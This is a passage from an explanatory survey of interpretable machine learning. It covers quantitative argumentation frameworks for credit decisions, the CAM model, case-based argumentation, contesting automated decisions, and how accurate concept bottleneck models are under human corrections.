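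Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, discuss a lender whose rules refuse anyone with a career break. One applicant's case could look like this as a set of arguments:

- A: The applicant has a job, so the bank should grant the loan.
- B: The applicant took a career break, so the employment was not continuous.
- C: The break was parental leave, which should not count.

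B attacks A, and C attacks B. The model first accepts every argument that has no attacker, which here means C. It then accepts every argument that the accepted ones defend, meaning that they attack all of its attackers. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so the model now accepts A too. It repeats this step until nothing changes. The resulting set, called the grounded extension, contains A and C, so the bank should grant the loan. Without C, the model would accept B and reject A.

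G₀ is the set of arguments without attackers, Gᵢ₊₁ is the set of all arguments that Gᵢ defends, and the grounded extension is the union of these sets. This rule is cautious. If two arguments attack each other and no other arguments are involved, it accepts neither, because each starts with an attacker. Less cautious rules can accept either one, but not both.

### Adding numbers

A lender usually wants a degree of risk as well as a yes or no. A quantitative argumentation framework therefore adds numbers to the graph. Each argument a has a base score β(a) between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. Each arrow from an argument b to an argument a has a weight w(b,a), positive if b supports a and negative if b attacks it. One common formula for the final strength is

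s(a) = logistic( ln( β(a) / (1 − β(a)) ) + Σ w(b,a) · s(b) ),

where the sum covers every b with an arrow to a, and the logistic function is the one from the melanoma example.

Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.7 with weight 2, and an attacker of strength 0.4 with weight −1.5. The base score contributes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The supporter adds 1.4 and the attacker subtracts 0.6, so the sum is 0.8 and the argument's strength is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. With a base score of 0.2, the first term would be −1.39 and the strength only 0.36. An argument with a lower base score needs more support before it becomes likely.

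The melanoma rule has this form. Its bias corresponds to a base score of about 0.08, and its three patterns are supporting arguments. Any CBM that adds up weighted concept scores and applies the logistic function is therefore a quantitative argumentation framework with a single layer of arguments. Further layers allow arguments for or against those arguments.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, list several alternatives to the logistic formula. With the same base score, supporter and attacker, but weights of 1 and −1, the logistic formula gives 0.57, DF-QuAD gives 0.65, and the quadratic energy model gives 0.54. A bank that refuses loans above a risk of 0.6 would refuse this applicant under DF-QuAD and accept them under the other two.

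Researchers choose between formulas partly by checking whether they behave sensibly. For instance, a supporter and an attacker of equal strength should cancel out, and strengthening an attacker should never make its target stronger. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, checked fourteen such properties. The logistic formula satisfied all of them except when the base score was exactly 0 or 1, because such scores can never change. DF-QuAD did worse; for example, if an argument has one supporter and one attacker at full strength, it returns the base score regardless of the argument's other supporters and attackers.

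If arguments attack each other in a cycle, their strengths may never settle on fixed values. Models for lending and fraud can avoid this by arranging the arguments as a tree, so that one pass from bottom to top computes the strength of every argument.

### CAM, a credit model built from arguments

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2022), at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Alibaba, built such a tree in *A Concept and Argumentation based Interpretable Model in High Risk Domains*. Their model, CAM, works on tables and needs no concept labels, because it finds its concepts in the written descriptions that usually accompany the columns of a business dataset.

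First, a language model turns each column's description into a vector, and CAM pairs up columns whose vectors are similar enough. In a credit dataset, for example, one column gives the number of a customer's instalment loans and another gives the percentage of their loans that are instalment loans. The two descriptions are similar, so the columns form a candidate concept, "instalment", which is what the descriptions have in common.

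CAM then learns the numbers. It fits a logistic regression that connects every column directly to the outcome. For each candidate concept, it removes the two direct arrows from columns j and k and sends them through a new node instead:

risk = logistic( b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + w_c · logistic( b_c + wⱼxⱼ + wₖxₖ ) ).

The sum now covers all the other columns, whose weights stay fixed while CAM learns the weights and bias of the new node. CAM keeps the concept if the AUC is at least as high as before and drops it otherwise. It can therefore keep a concept that adds no accuracy, which makes sense if the purpose is to make the model easier to read. CAM then repeats the process on the kept concepts and the leftover columns, which can produce concepts made of other concepts, until it finds no new ones.

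On the FICO credit data, this left 11 nodes directly below "risk" instead of one for each of the 23 columns, which makes the reasons for a decision easier to take in. Six of the nodes were concepts that together covered 18 columns. One of them, "inquiry", combines the months since a lender last requested the customer's credit report with a lower-level concept for the number of requests. That concept combines two nearly identical columns, the number of requests in the past six months with and without the most recent week. More requests raise the risk, and more accounts paid on time lower it, as a loan officer would expect.

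A user can question the model about one applicant. In Chi and colleagues' example, the applicant's risk is 0.92. When the user asks why, CAM returns two arguments that support a high risk and so count against the applicant: "instalment" at 0.69 and "trade record" at 0.40. Asking about "instalment" brings up two more supporting arguments, "instalment fraction" at 0.54 and "instalment trades" at 0.30. The instalment fraction depends on the instalment burden, at the maximum of 1.0, and the percentage of instalment trades, at 0.22. If the user asks about the burden, CAM shows the applicant's actual figure, 471%.

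The burden is the balance on instalment loans divided by the amount originally borrowed. Owing nearly five times the original loan is strange enough that a loan officer might check the record for a mistake. A score of 0.92 alone would not have prompted this check. If the burden figure is wrong, the officer can correct it and run the model again.

The officer can't correct the concepts in the same way. In the knee model, radiologists had labelled the bone spurs, so the score for bone spurs had a right answer. Nobody labelled "instalment" in CAM, and its value of 0.69 is whatever mixture of columns helped to predict default. People can name CAM's concepts, but they can check only the columns used to compute them, because no document in the applicant's file shows what a concept's value should have been.

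### How accurate is CAM?

Chi and colleagues compared CAM with several other models on four datasets, using five random splits of each. The table shows the average AUC in per cent. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model like the one for pneumonia, and XGBoost is a version of boosted trees.

| Data | Cases | CAM | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
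| FICO credit | 9,871 | 80.20 | 79.74 | 80.09 | 79.88 |
| MIMIC-III hospital records | 27,348 | 79.76 | 77.66 | 80.71 | 81.99 |
| Alibaba fraud, first set | 96,452 | 93.12 | 86.04 | 94.96 | 97.13 |
| Alibaba fraud, second set | 98,936 | 96.16 | 83.94 | 96.17 | 97.14 |

CAM has the highest AUC on the credit data, but its lead is only about a tenth of a percentage point, and its own AUC varied by about one point between splits. Nearly all models do equally well on this dataset, as Rudin, Zhong and colleagues found with their seven, so the result is weak evidence about whether CAM gives up accuracy.

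XGBoost did better on the other three. The four-point gap on the first fraud set means that CAM ranked an honest case above a fraudulent one in 6.9% of pairs, 2.4 times as often as XGBoost, which did so in 2.9%. That difference might matter to a company that investigates only its most suspicious transactions.

The explainable boosting machine is a more useful comparison for judging the arguments, because people can read it too. It beat CAM by one to two points on the hospital data and the first fraud set, and was level with it on the second. It averaged 87.98 over all four datasets, against 87.31 for CAM. On this evidence, an organisation that wants a readable model for tabular data can do at least as well without arguments.

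CAM's large gains over logistic regression may not come from its concepts either. Before training CAM, Chi and colleagues divided each column into ranges and gave each range its own yes-or-no input. This lets a model learn that, say, both very low and very high values are suspicious, which one weight per column cannot express. They describe no such step for the logistic regression, and they did not test CAM's inputs without its concepts. An ordinary neural network scored 71.54 on the second fraud set, far below logistic regression, and its results varied widely between splits. This suggests the network was badly tuned, so CAM's lead over it is weak evidence that CAM is the better method.

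CAM's reported figures may be slightly too high. Chi and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and evaluated on the other 20%, but they also used that 20% to decide which concepts to keep. They mention no separate test set, so the reported AUC would come from the same cases that helped to choose the model.

### What the arguments add

CAM uses the same formula as a small neural network. Potyka showed that a standard network with logistic units is a quantitative argumentation framework in which every unit is an argument. A unit's bias corresponds to its base score, positive weights are supports, and negative weights are attacks. Either one can be translated into the other without changing any outputs.

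So calling a model argumentative does not make it readable. Chi and colleagues' comparison network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. A logistic version for the credit data would be an argumentation framework with 192 unnamed intermediate arguments and 11,200 attacks and supports. Potyka acknowledges that such networks remain hard to understand because they are so large and dense, and expects the connection between neural networks and argumentation to be more useful for building sparse networks. CAM is readable because it has few arrows and its nodes have names, and a neural network with the same arrows and names would be just as readable.

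Decision trees can also be rewritten as arguments. In *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks*, Rizzo and Longo (2023) convert a tree into a graph of arguments, then merge arguments to make the graph smaller. The graph makes the same predictions as the tree, so any benefit must come from being easier to understand. They measured the graph's size but did not ask people to use it. They note that other researchers often assume argument-based models are easy to understand without checking.

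The structure could still support a better explanation that presents both sides, but CAM's dialogue presents only one. Its rules give at most two arguments at each step. If the risk is above 0.5, these are the two strongest supporters; otherwise, they are attackers. An applicant with a risk of 0.92 therefore learns what counted against them but not whether years of punctual payments lowered their risk, although the graph contains that information. For concepts lower in the graph, the rules allow only supporters.

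The dialogue also leaves out the weights and base scores. A risk of 0.92 corresponds to a sum of about 2.44 in the formula. The user learns that "instalment" is 0.69 and "trade record" 0.40, but not how much each contributes to the 2.44. The user therefore cannot tell whether a lower instalment debt would have changed the decision. The additive rule in the melanoma example shows this directly. A dialogue could easily include the weights and the opposing arguments, so these omissions are faults of CAM's explanations, not of argumentation in general.

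CAM also depends on people, despite its automatic search. Chi and colleagues write that concept names still rely on descriptions that humans abstract from the columns. They report that CAM has helped users at Alibaba understand decisions, but they did not collect or evaluate those users' feedback.

There is little evidence from other argument-based systems. In their review of the field, *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) call the lack of user studies a crucial gap. They warn that without such studies, people may continue to see the benefits for explanation as "somewhat speculative". Their warning is more convincing because several of them have spent years developing these systems.

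Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni represented a text classifier as an argument graph that makes the same predictions. In two user studies, people found the resulting explanations more plausible and helpful than those from other methods. But a plausible explanation can also make people accept a wrong answer, so these ratings don't show that users would catch more mistakes.

The review also casts doubt on whether these graphs match the way people reason. Rosenfeld and Kraus gave 64 people part of a discussion and asked them to choose one of four arguments to continue it. In 67.3% of cases, the participants chose an argument that the theory counted as justified. In free discussions, people chose such arguments no more often than chance. A theory of good argument doesn't have to describe what people do, but designers can't assume that users will find a graph natural.

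### Past cases as arguments

Čyras, Satoh and Toni introduced another design in 2016, abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), which uses no learned weights. Its arguments are past cases and their outcomes. The developer chooses a default outcome, which applies unless some past case defeats it. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) describes the default as a sort of bias. It works like a burden of proof, since the default determines the outcome for people unlike anyone in the records.

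The graph follows from three rules:

1. A past case attacks another with a different outcome if it has all the same features and at least one more. When several cases could do so, only those with the smallest difference attack.
2. The default counts as a case with no features, so others can attack it in the same way.
3. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new one lacks, which removes irrelevant precedents.

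If the default stands under Dung's rule, the model predicts it. Otherwise it predicts the opposite.

*Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) gives a small medical example. The model's default prediction is poor health. Of three past patients, one exercised and ate well and was in good health, one slept well and was in good health, and one had an infection and was in poor health. A new patient exercises and eats well but has an infection. The new case attacks the case of the patient who slept well, because the new case doesn't include sleep. No case attacks that of the patient who exercised and ate well, and it defeats the default, so the model predicts good health.

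The infection did not affect this prediction, because the infected patient's record can attack another patient's only if it contains all of that patient's features, and it contains neither exercise nor diet. A doctor would probably object to ignoring the infection, so Gould and colleagues let users rank groups of features. If users rank infection and sleep above exercise and diet, the infected patient's case attacks the healthy one, the default stands, and the prediction becomes poor health.

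A test of this approach used activity data from wrist sensors and symptom questionnaires from patients with brain tumours to predict whether the disease would progress or the patient would die by the next MRI scan. Plain AA-CBR was right in 72% of cases, the same as a decision tree. Ranking the sensor data above the questionnaires raised this to 78%, and the model found 79% of the patients whose disease had progressed, compared with 63% for the tree. When the models also received the number of earlier progressions, the best version of AA-CBR reached 80% and the tree 75%.

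These results suggest that a doctor's knowledge can improve such a model, but the benefit depends on how the ranking is applied. A simpler method of applying the same ranking reduced accuracy to 60%. Gould and colleagues compared their models only with other interpretable ones, so the study cannot show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by replacing a black box with one of these models.

The explanation is a debate between past cases. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) gives an example about eligibility for a benefit, where a tree shows which past cases won and lost, with details such as age and paid contributions. Claimants can compare these with their own situation, which makes the explanation more concrete than a weight of 1.5.

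However, AA-CBR can be fragile. If two past patients have identical features but different outcomes, their records attack each other, and Dung's cautious rule may accept neither. Medical and credit records contain many such pairs, because outcomes depend partly on unrecorded factors. Some past cases also have no influence on any prediction. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) calls these cases "spikes" and tries to give them influence by allowing cases with the same outcome to support each other. A single new record can reverse a prediction, as in a homicide example in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020).

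The method needs cases that someone has already broken down into features. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) tries to extend it to images by using a neural network to find the objects in them, and *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models for cases without a list of features. In both, the first step is again opaque, like the concept detector in a CBM.

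### Do argument graphs make decisions easier to contest?

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Leofante and colleagues argue that computational argumentation is "ideally suited" to supporting this right. In their view, the person contesting a decision needs an explanation and grounds for objecting, the system needs a way to correct the problem, and both need a way to interact.

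People can contest a model's decision, its reasoning in a particular case, or the model as a whole. An applicant can dispute a refusal without knowing how the model works. They can also dispute the reasoning, for instance by objecting that parental leave should not have interrupted their employment record. A regulator can dispute the whole model because it disadvantages parents. A LIME or SHAP explanation that lists "career breaks" as the main factor is enough for the first kind of objection. The other two require knowing the rule that turns any break into a lack of continuous employment, which such an explanation doesn't reveal.

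This is a good argument for showing people the rule but a weaker one for using graphs, since Leofante and colleagues' example is three short if-then rules, which an applicant could read without knowing any theory of argumentation. A points score with "career break: −20" would also show that the reason for the break makes no difference.

Argumentation has a clearer advantage when somebody wants to repair the decision. In the graph at the start of this section, adding argument C reverses the refusal without changing A or B. In AA-CBR, adding a precedent can do the same. Suppose the default is to grant the loan and one past applicant with a career break was refused. The bank can add a case with the features "career break" and "parental leave" and the outcome "grant". That case attacks the earlier refusal whenever a later applicant has taken parental leave. It is irrelevant to someone who took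 a break for another reason, so their outcome stays the same. The correction therefore applies to everyone in the same position as the applicant who complained.

Adding an argument to a quantitative framework such as CAM is harder, because every argument needs a weight. If the bank never recorded the reasons for career breaks, it has no data for learning the weight of parental leave. Someone would have to make up the weight, and the objection's success would depend on it.

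Yin and colleagues propose a method for changing existing weights. A person states the strength they want for an argument, and the method calculates how sensitive the current strength is to each weight, then adjusts the weights in small steps. In the example with a strength of 0.69, reducing the supporter's weight from 2 to about 0.86 would lower the strength to 0.5. Some target strengths can't be reached because Yin and colleagues allow only weights up to 1 in size. With the logistic formula, for example, an argument with a base score of 0.5 and a single supporter of strength 0.7 can't get above 0.67. They tested the method on artificial graphs, not on real decisions.

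In one example, a film recommender's weights represent a viewer's taste, so it is reasonable to lower the weight of acting for a viewer who cares little about it. But a bank's weights apply to every customer, so lowering the weight of instalment debt until one applicant passes would change the decisions for others too. The method can find weights that produce the desired answer, but the bank still has to decide whether the applicant deserves it.

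Leofante and colleagues leave evidence for their claim to future work and acknowledge that a complete system would need considerable engineering. They cite a user study in which the chance to contest a decision affected how fair people thought it was, but the study concerned contesting in general. To test the claim about argumentation, researchers would have to give some refused applicants an argument graph and others an equally readable points score, then compare how many wrong refusals each group overturned.

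## How much accuracy is lost, and can human corrections win it back?

CAM matched the strongest black box on credit data but scored four AUC points lower on one fraud dataset. Other concept-based models range from slightly better than a black box to much worse. People can recover some of the loss by correcting wrong concept scores, if they know the right values and the model responds sensibly to the corrections.

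### Why accuracy falls

The label predictor in a CBM receives only concept scores, so it gives the same answer for any two cases with the same scores. Suppose 100 moles show none of the three patterns in the melanoma example, but ten of them are melanomas that a specialist would recognise by their colour, which is not on the list of concepts. The label predictor is most accurate if it answers "no" for all 100, which is right for 90 but misses all ten melanomas. A black box that receives the whole photograph could learn to use the colour.

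More generally, even with perfect concept values, no label predictor can be right more often than the average of

max P(y | c),

which is the share of the most common outcome among cases with the same concepts. For these moles the limit is 90%, and no amount of training raises it.

A list like this is an incomplete concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for a complete one as

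I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the input X would further reduce uncertainty about the outcome Y for someone who already knew the concepts C. If colour determined the diagnosis, this value would be 0.47 bits for the 100 moles. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept sets normal in practice, because concept labels are expensive and developers can hardly list in advance everything a future task will need.

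Detection errors reduce accuracy even when the list is complete. If a model uses m concepts and the detector gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a case is

1 − (1 − ε)^m.

With 27 concepts and a 1% error rate on each, about 24% of cases contain at least one error. With a 3% error rate, about 56% do, so a detector that is 97% accurate on each concept can get every concept right in fewer than half the cases.

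Not every error changes the decision. In the melanoma example, a veil score of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would raise the sum from −0.5 to −0.25, and the answer would still be "no". Errors matter most when a decision requires many conditions to hold at once, as when a clerk checks that an application is complete.

The label predictor can also be too simple for the task. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the outcome, but a weighted sum can't express the rule. If the sum is negative with neither concept and positive with either one alone, it must be positive with both. A small decision tree could express the rule and remain readable.

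### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues made the first close comparison of CBMs with standard networks. The table shows each model's typical error in the knee grade, which runs from 0 to 3, and the share of bird photographs it assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee grade error (root mean square) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| CBM, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
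| CBM, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| CBM, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the CBMs did slightly better than the standard network. The task favoured them because radiologists assign the grade using the same features that the CBMs use as concepts, so the list of concepts is nearly complete by definition.

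The bird list is also close to complete, since the cleaned labels give every member of a species the same 112 attributes. The detector probably causes most of the loss there. In the sequential and independent versions, it got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or almost four per photograph. Joint training recovered most of the loss by letting the concept scores shift towards whatever helped identify the species.

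The network in the last row also learned to predict the concepts, but it did not have to use those predictions to make its decision. It had the lowest error on the birds, so the concept labels improved accuracy there, and restricting the decision to concept scores reduced it. The joint CBM lost 3.7 points compared with this network, which learned from the same labels, instead of 2.4. But changing one of this network's concept predictions has no effect on its answer, so people cannot correct the answer that way.

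Koh and colleagues also worked out when a bottleneck should help. They compared an independently trained CBM with a standard model in a simplified setting where every relationship is linear and the concepts are complete. For a large number of training cases, the ratio of their excess errors, meaning the errors beyond what is unavoidable, is at most

( (k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² ).

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the final labels and the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and four times as much noise in the final labels as in the concept labels, the CBM's excess error is at most 21% of the standard model's. A CBM does well in this setting because precise concept labels identify a few useful quantities, which it would otherwise have to find among many inputs using noisy final labels.

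On the bird photographs, the joint CBM became more accurate than the standard network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto one kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images and the joint CBM in 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the detector for that attribute was trained on many backgrounds and relied less on any one of them. The experiment is artificial, and they don't expect every list of concepts to give this protection. Still, a hospital that compares models only on images from its own scanner could overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using a CBM on images from other scanners.

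Corrections helped on both tasks. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, they had to correct several groups of attributes to get a large gain, partly because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the photograph.

These gains are optimistic estimates because the corrections came from the dataset and contained no mistakes. For the birds, the "true" attributes were those of the species, so a correction could reveal information about the species that a person looking at the photograph would not know. For the knees, corrections helped less when the label predictor was a weighted sum, which is easier to read, than when it was a three-layer network, although both versions had been about equally accurate before the corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain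 the difference.

### Robots with known rules

With real data, researchers rarely know whether a model failed because of its design, a missing concept or bad labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on CBMs and related models and found that 72 used the same bird photographs, whose labels are noisy and partly missing. They therefore built artificial tasks where they set the rule themselves.

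In one task, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot gets a score:

- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- 8 points for pointy feet
- −3 for knees and −2 for elbows
- −16.5 for every robot

The probability of being a Glorp is the logistic function of 4.2 times the score. A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. If it also has knees, it scores −1.5 and is almost certainly a Drent.

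The models were trained on 3,800 images of 32 by 32 pixels. At that resolution, the detector did no better than chance on knees. A black box classified 88% of the test robots correctly. The CBM's label predictor was a logistic regression trained on true concept values.

Skirzyński and colleagues then simulated corrections. They selected only robots for which a correction had more than a 20% chance of changing the answer, and corrected the concepts most likely to change it. The corrections came from the true labels, a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, or a language model given a larger image. The table shows the CBM's accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

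| Concepts | Corrected by | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right concepts | True labels | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Right concepts | 80% expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Right concepts | Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Found from a sample | True labels | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Found from a sample | 80% expert | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
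| Found from a sample | Language model | 77.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Machine-labelled | True labels | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the CBM beat the black box by four points, and one correction per robot achieved almost all of the gain. With the expert who was right about 80% of the concepts, one correction brought the CBM about level with the black box, but further corrections lowered its accuracy to 86.0% because the expert overwrote many scores that the detector had got right. If real experts behave similarly, a hospital would do better to ask its doctors about the one or two concepts that the detector handles badly than to have them review the full list.

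The language model was also right about 80% of the concepts on average, but its corrections were much less useful. Across the first two concept lists, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes concerned knees, where it was right only half the time, and knees needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the correctors' results swapped too. A human reviewer's average accuracy could be just as misleading about how much their corrections help.

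The comparison with the black box is somewhat unfair, because only the CBM received the expert's information. A black box with an extra input for the expert's information about knees might gain as much, but the benchmark includes no such model. A CBM's advantage is that the expert can supply information about any concept on its list, so developers do not have to choose the concept in advance.

The list "found from a sample" simulates what annotators would write down if they had seen only the training robots. Those robots had six kinds of feet, so the list has a concept for each kind instead of one for "pointy". There were ten kinds in the test set, and 40% of the test robots had a kind not seen in training. For these robots, the correct value of every foot concept is "no", so the label predictor gets no information about whether the feet are pointy. Human corrections cannot add this information,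 because "pointy" is not on the list. Even with every concept corrected, the predictor classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

For the machine-labelled version, the researchers kept this list but replaced the human labels with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase. Correcting those scores to the true labels lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than guessing. In a further test, the researchers "corrected" each score to the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. On the robots they changed, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, almost as much as with true labels (14.7). The exact scores evidently carried extra information that the label predictor relied on, and any correction erased it.

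Skirzyński and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs. On a set of skin lesions, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM with doctors' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A CBM with CLIP labels started at 69.7% and ended at 68.8%, after falling as low as 60.0% with up to two corrections. On 25 species of birds, full corrections lowered the CLIP version's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised the other's from 39.6% to 70.6%. The bird figures come from a single run, but they show that the CBM that is more accurate before corrections can be the worse choice for an expert who will correct it.

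### A sensible constraint that backfires

Developers sometimes require a weight to have a particular sign so that, for example, a symptom can never lower the estimated risk. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with the robots by forbidding a negative weight for knees. The true weight is negative, but a developer could easily rule that out by mistake, since both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise them. The constraint pushed the learned weight to zero.

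In training, the constrained model was 91.5% accurate and the unconstrained one 93.0%, a difference that few developers would worry about. On the test robots, the constrained model was more accurate before any corrections, because it ignored a concept that the detector predicted no better than chance. Correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model, which ended up clearly ahead. A developer who tested only the uncorrected models would therefore have chosen the one that was less accurate after correction.

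When one outcome is rare, a model's accuracy before correction can also be a poor guide to how much corrections will help. In a variant of the task, 87.5% of the robots were Glorps, so a model could score 87.5% by always answering "Glorp". The CBM with the right concepts started lower, at 83.9%, but reached 97.3% with perfect corrections and 90.6% with the 80% expert. A probabilistic variant of the CBM started at 87.5% and stayed there after one correction. It stores one vector for "present" and one for "absent" for each concept, and a correction switches between them. For concepts that the detector couldn't recognise, the two vectors were nearly identical, so switching had almost no effect.

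### Checking Sudoku boards

CBMs did far better when the task was to handle routine cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. In the benchmark's second task, a model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts covers one row, column or block, and is true if that group contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model can pass a board to a person instead of answering, and the researchers set its threshold so that it should be right on 99% of the boards it decides.

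A person who receives a board can also check a few concepts and rerun the model. The "work saved" is the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of the 27 concepts that the person has to check.

| Pixels per cell | Black box decides | CBM decides alone | CBM decides, up to 3 checks (work saved) | CBM decides, all checks (work saved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6% | 79.8% | 84.0% (81.9%) | 88.5% (74.5%) |
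| 10 | 4.3% | 58.8% | 70.6% (66.6%) | 88.5% (66.6%) |

The black box was rarely confident enough to reach the 99% target. It had to learn the rules of a valid board from 600 training boards with one label each, whereas the CBM also received 27 concept labels per board. With many more boards, the black box might have caught up. The task also suits a CBM unusually well, since the concepts are complete and the rule is simple. Skirzyński and colleagues don't expect the result to carry over to every task, but they do expect it to carry over to document checks, where a valid form must also meet many conditions.

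The task also shows how detection errors add up in practice. The detector was right on 97.5% of the concepts at 50 pixels per cell and 92.3% at 10 pixels. If the errors were independent, about half of the boards would contain a mistake at the higher resolution and 88% at the lower. The researchers measured 25.4% and 58.7%, because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once, so errors cluster. The formula comes closer when applied to the 81 digits, of which the model misread 0.3% and 1.1%, giving 22% and 59%. Developers should therefore apply it to events that fail separately, such as misread digits, even if these are not the concepts.

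Checking more concepts did not always save more work. After a person had verified all 27 concepts, the CBM still abstained on 42% of the boards it had originally abstained on at the higher resolution. Its label predictor adds up weighted concepts, and it gave boards with two broken constraints an 89% probability of being valid. Anyone who knows Sudoku could replace this predictor with the rule that all 27 concepts must hold. In a separate experiment with wrong labels on 30% of the training boards, a CBM with this fixed rule lost no accuracy, one with a learned label predictor lost about 5 points, and the black box lost about 20. Organisations that already know the rule, as with many eligibility checks, have little reason to learn one from data.

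### Concept embeddings

One way to recover lost accuracy is to let each concept carry more than a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors, or lists of numbers, for every concept. One represents the concept as present (c⁺) and the other as absent (c⁻). If p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, the label predictor receives the mixture

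ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

A correction sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the method randomly replaces p with the true value (a quarter of the time in the experiments) so that the label predictor learns to work with corrections. Both vectors depend on the input, so they can carry information that is missing from the list of concepts. With 16 numbers per vector, the label predictor would receive 160 numbers for the ten knee concepts instead of ten.

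On a task with 256 classes of celebrity faces and only six concepts, one of these concept embedding models (CEMs) was five points more accurate than a network without concepts. On one artificial task, models with the extra numbers beat ordinary CBMs by up to 45 points. CEMs also responded well to corrections and tolerated a few wrong ones.

However, a CEM's displayed scores no longer account for its decision. A doctor may see the same scores for two moles, including "streaks: 0.9", and get different answers because the vectors behind the scores differ in ways the named concepts don't describe. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that CEMs may be less interpretable than ordinary CBMs, since their vectors tend to carry more information unrelated to the concept.

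The extra numbers also don't reliably make up for a missing concept. On the robots, with concepts found from a sample, the CEM was right 85.8% of the time before corrections, eight points more than the CBM. Perfect corrections raised its accuracy only to about 88%, level with the black box. Skirzyński and colleagues looked for the missing foot shape in the CEM's vectors. A simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could identify the shape from the vectors with 99% accuracy. One trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. The vectors therefore contained the foot shape, but in a form that a label predictor trained on the familiar kinds could not use.

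### Side channels

A more direct remedy is a side channel, which carries information from the input to the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. The model becomes y = f(c, z), where z is this extra information. The clinic in the melanoma example could add a few unnamed numbers computed from the photograph, and one of them might come to represent colour during training.

A model with unnamed extra numbers, z, may use them for everything. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, such models were accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect, and after several corrections they were less accurate than even ordinary concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Users see a list of familiar concepts that may have had almost no influence on the answer.

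Debot and Marra propose a way to measure this. They run the model normally, then replace z with a fixed value that is the same for every case, and count how often the answer stays the same. They call this share the Sidechannel Independence Score:

SIS = P( answer with z = answer without z ).

A score of 100% means the side channel never changed a decision. At 60%, it changed four decisions in ten, and the concepts alone do not explain those decisions. By this definition, a CEM's vectors are also a side channel.

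Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient without the side channel. Debot and Marra then added a penalty during training for any difference between the answers with and without z. On celebrity faces, the most accurate model of one kind reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair", which the model used to predict whether a person was young. It also made the models respond better to corrections.

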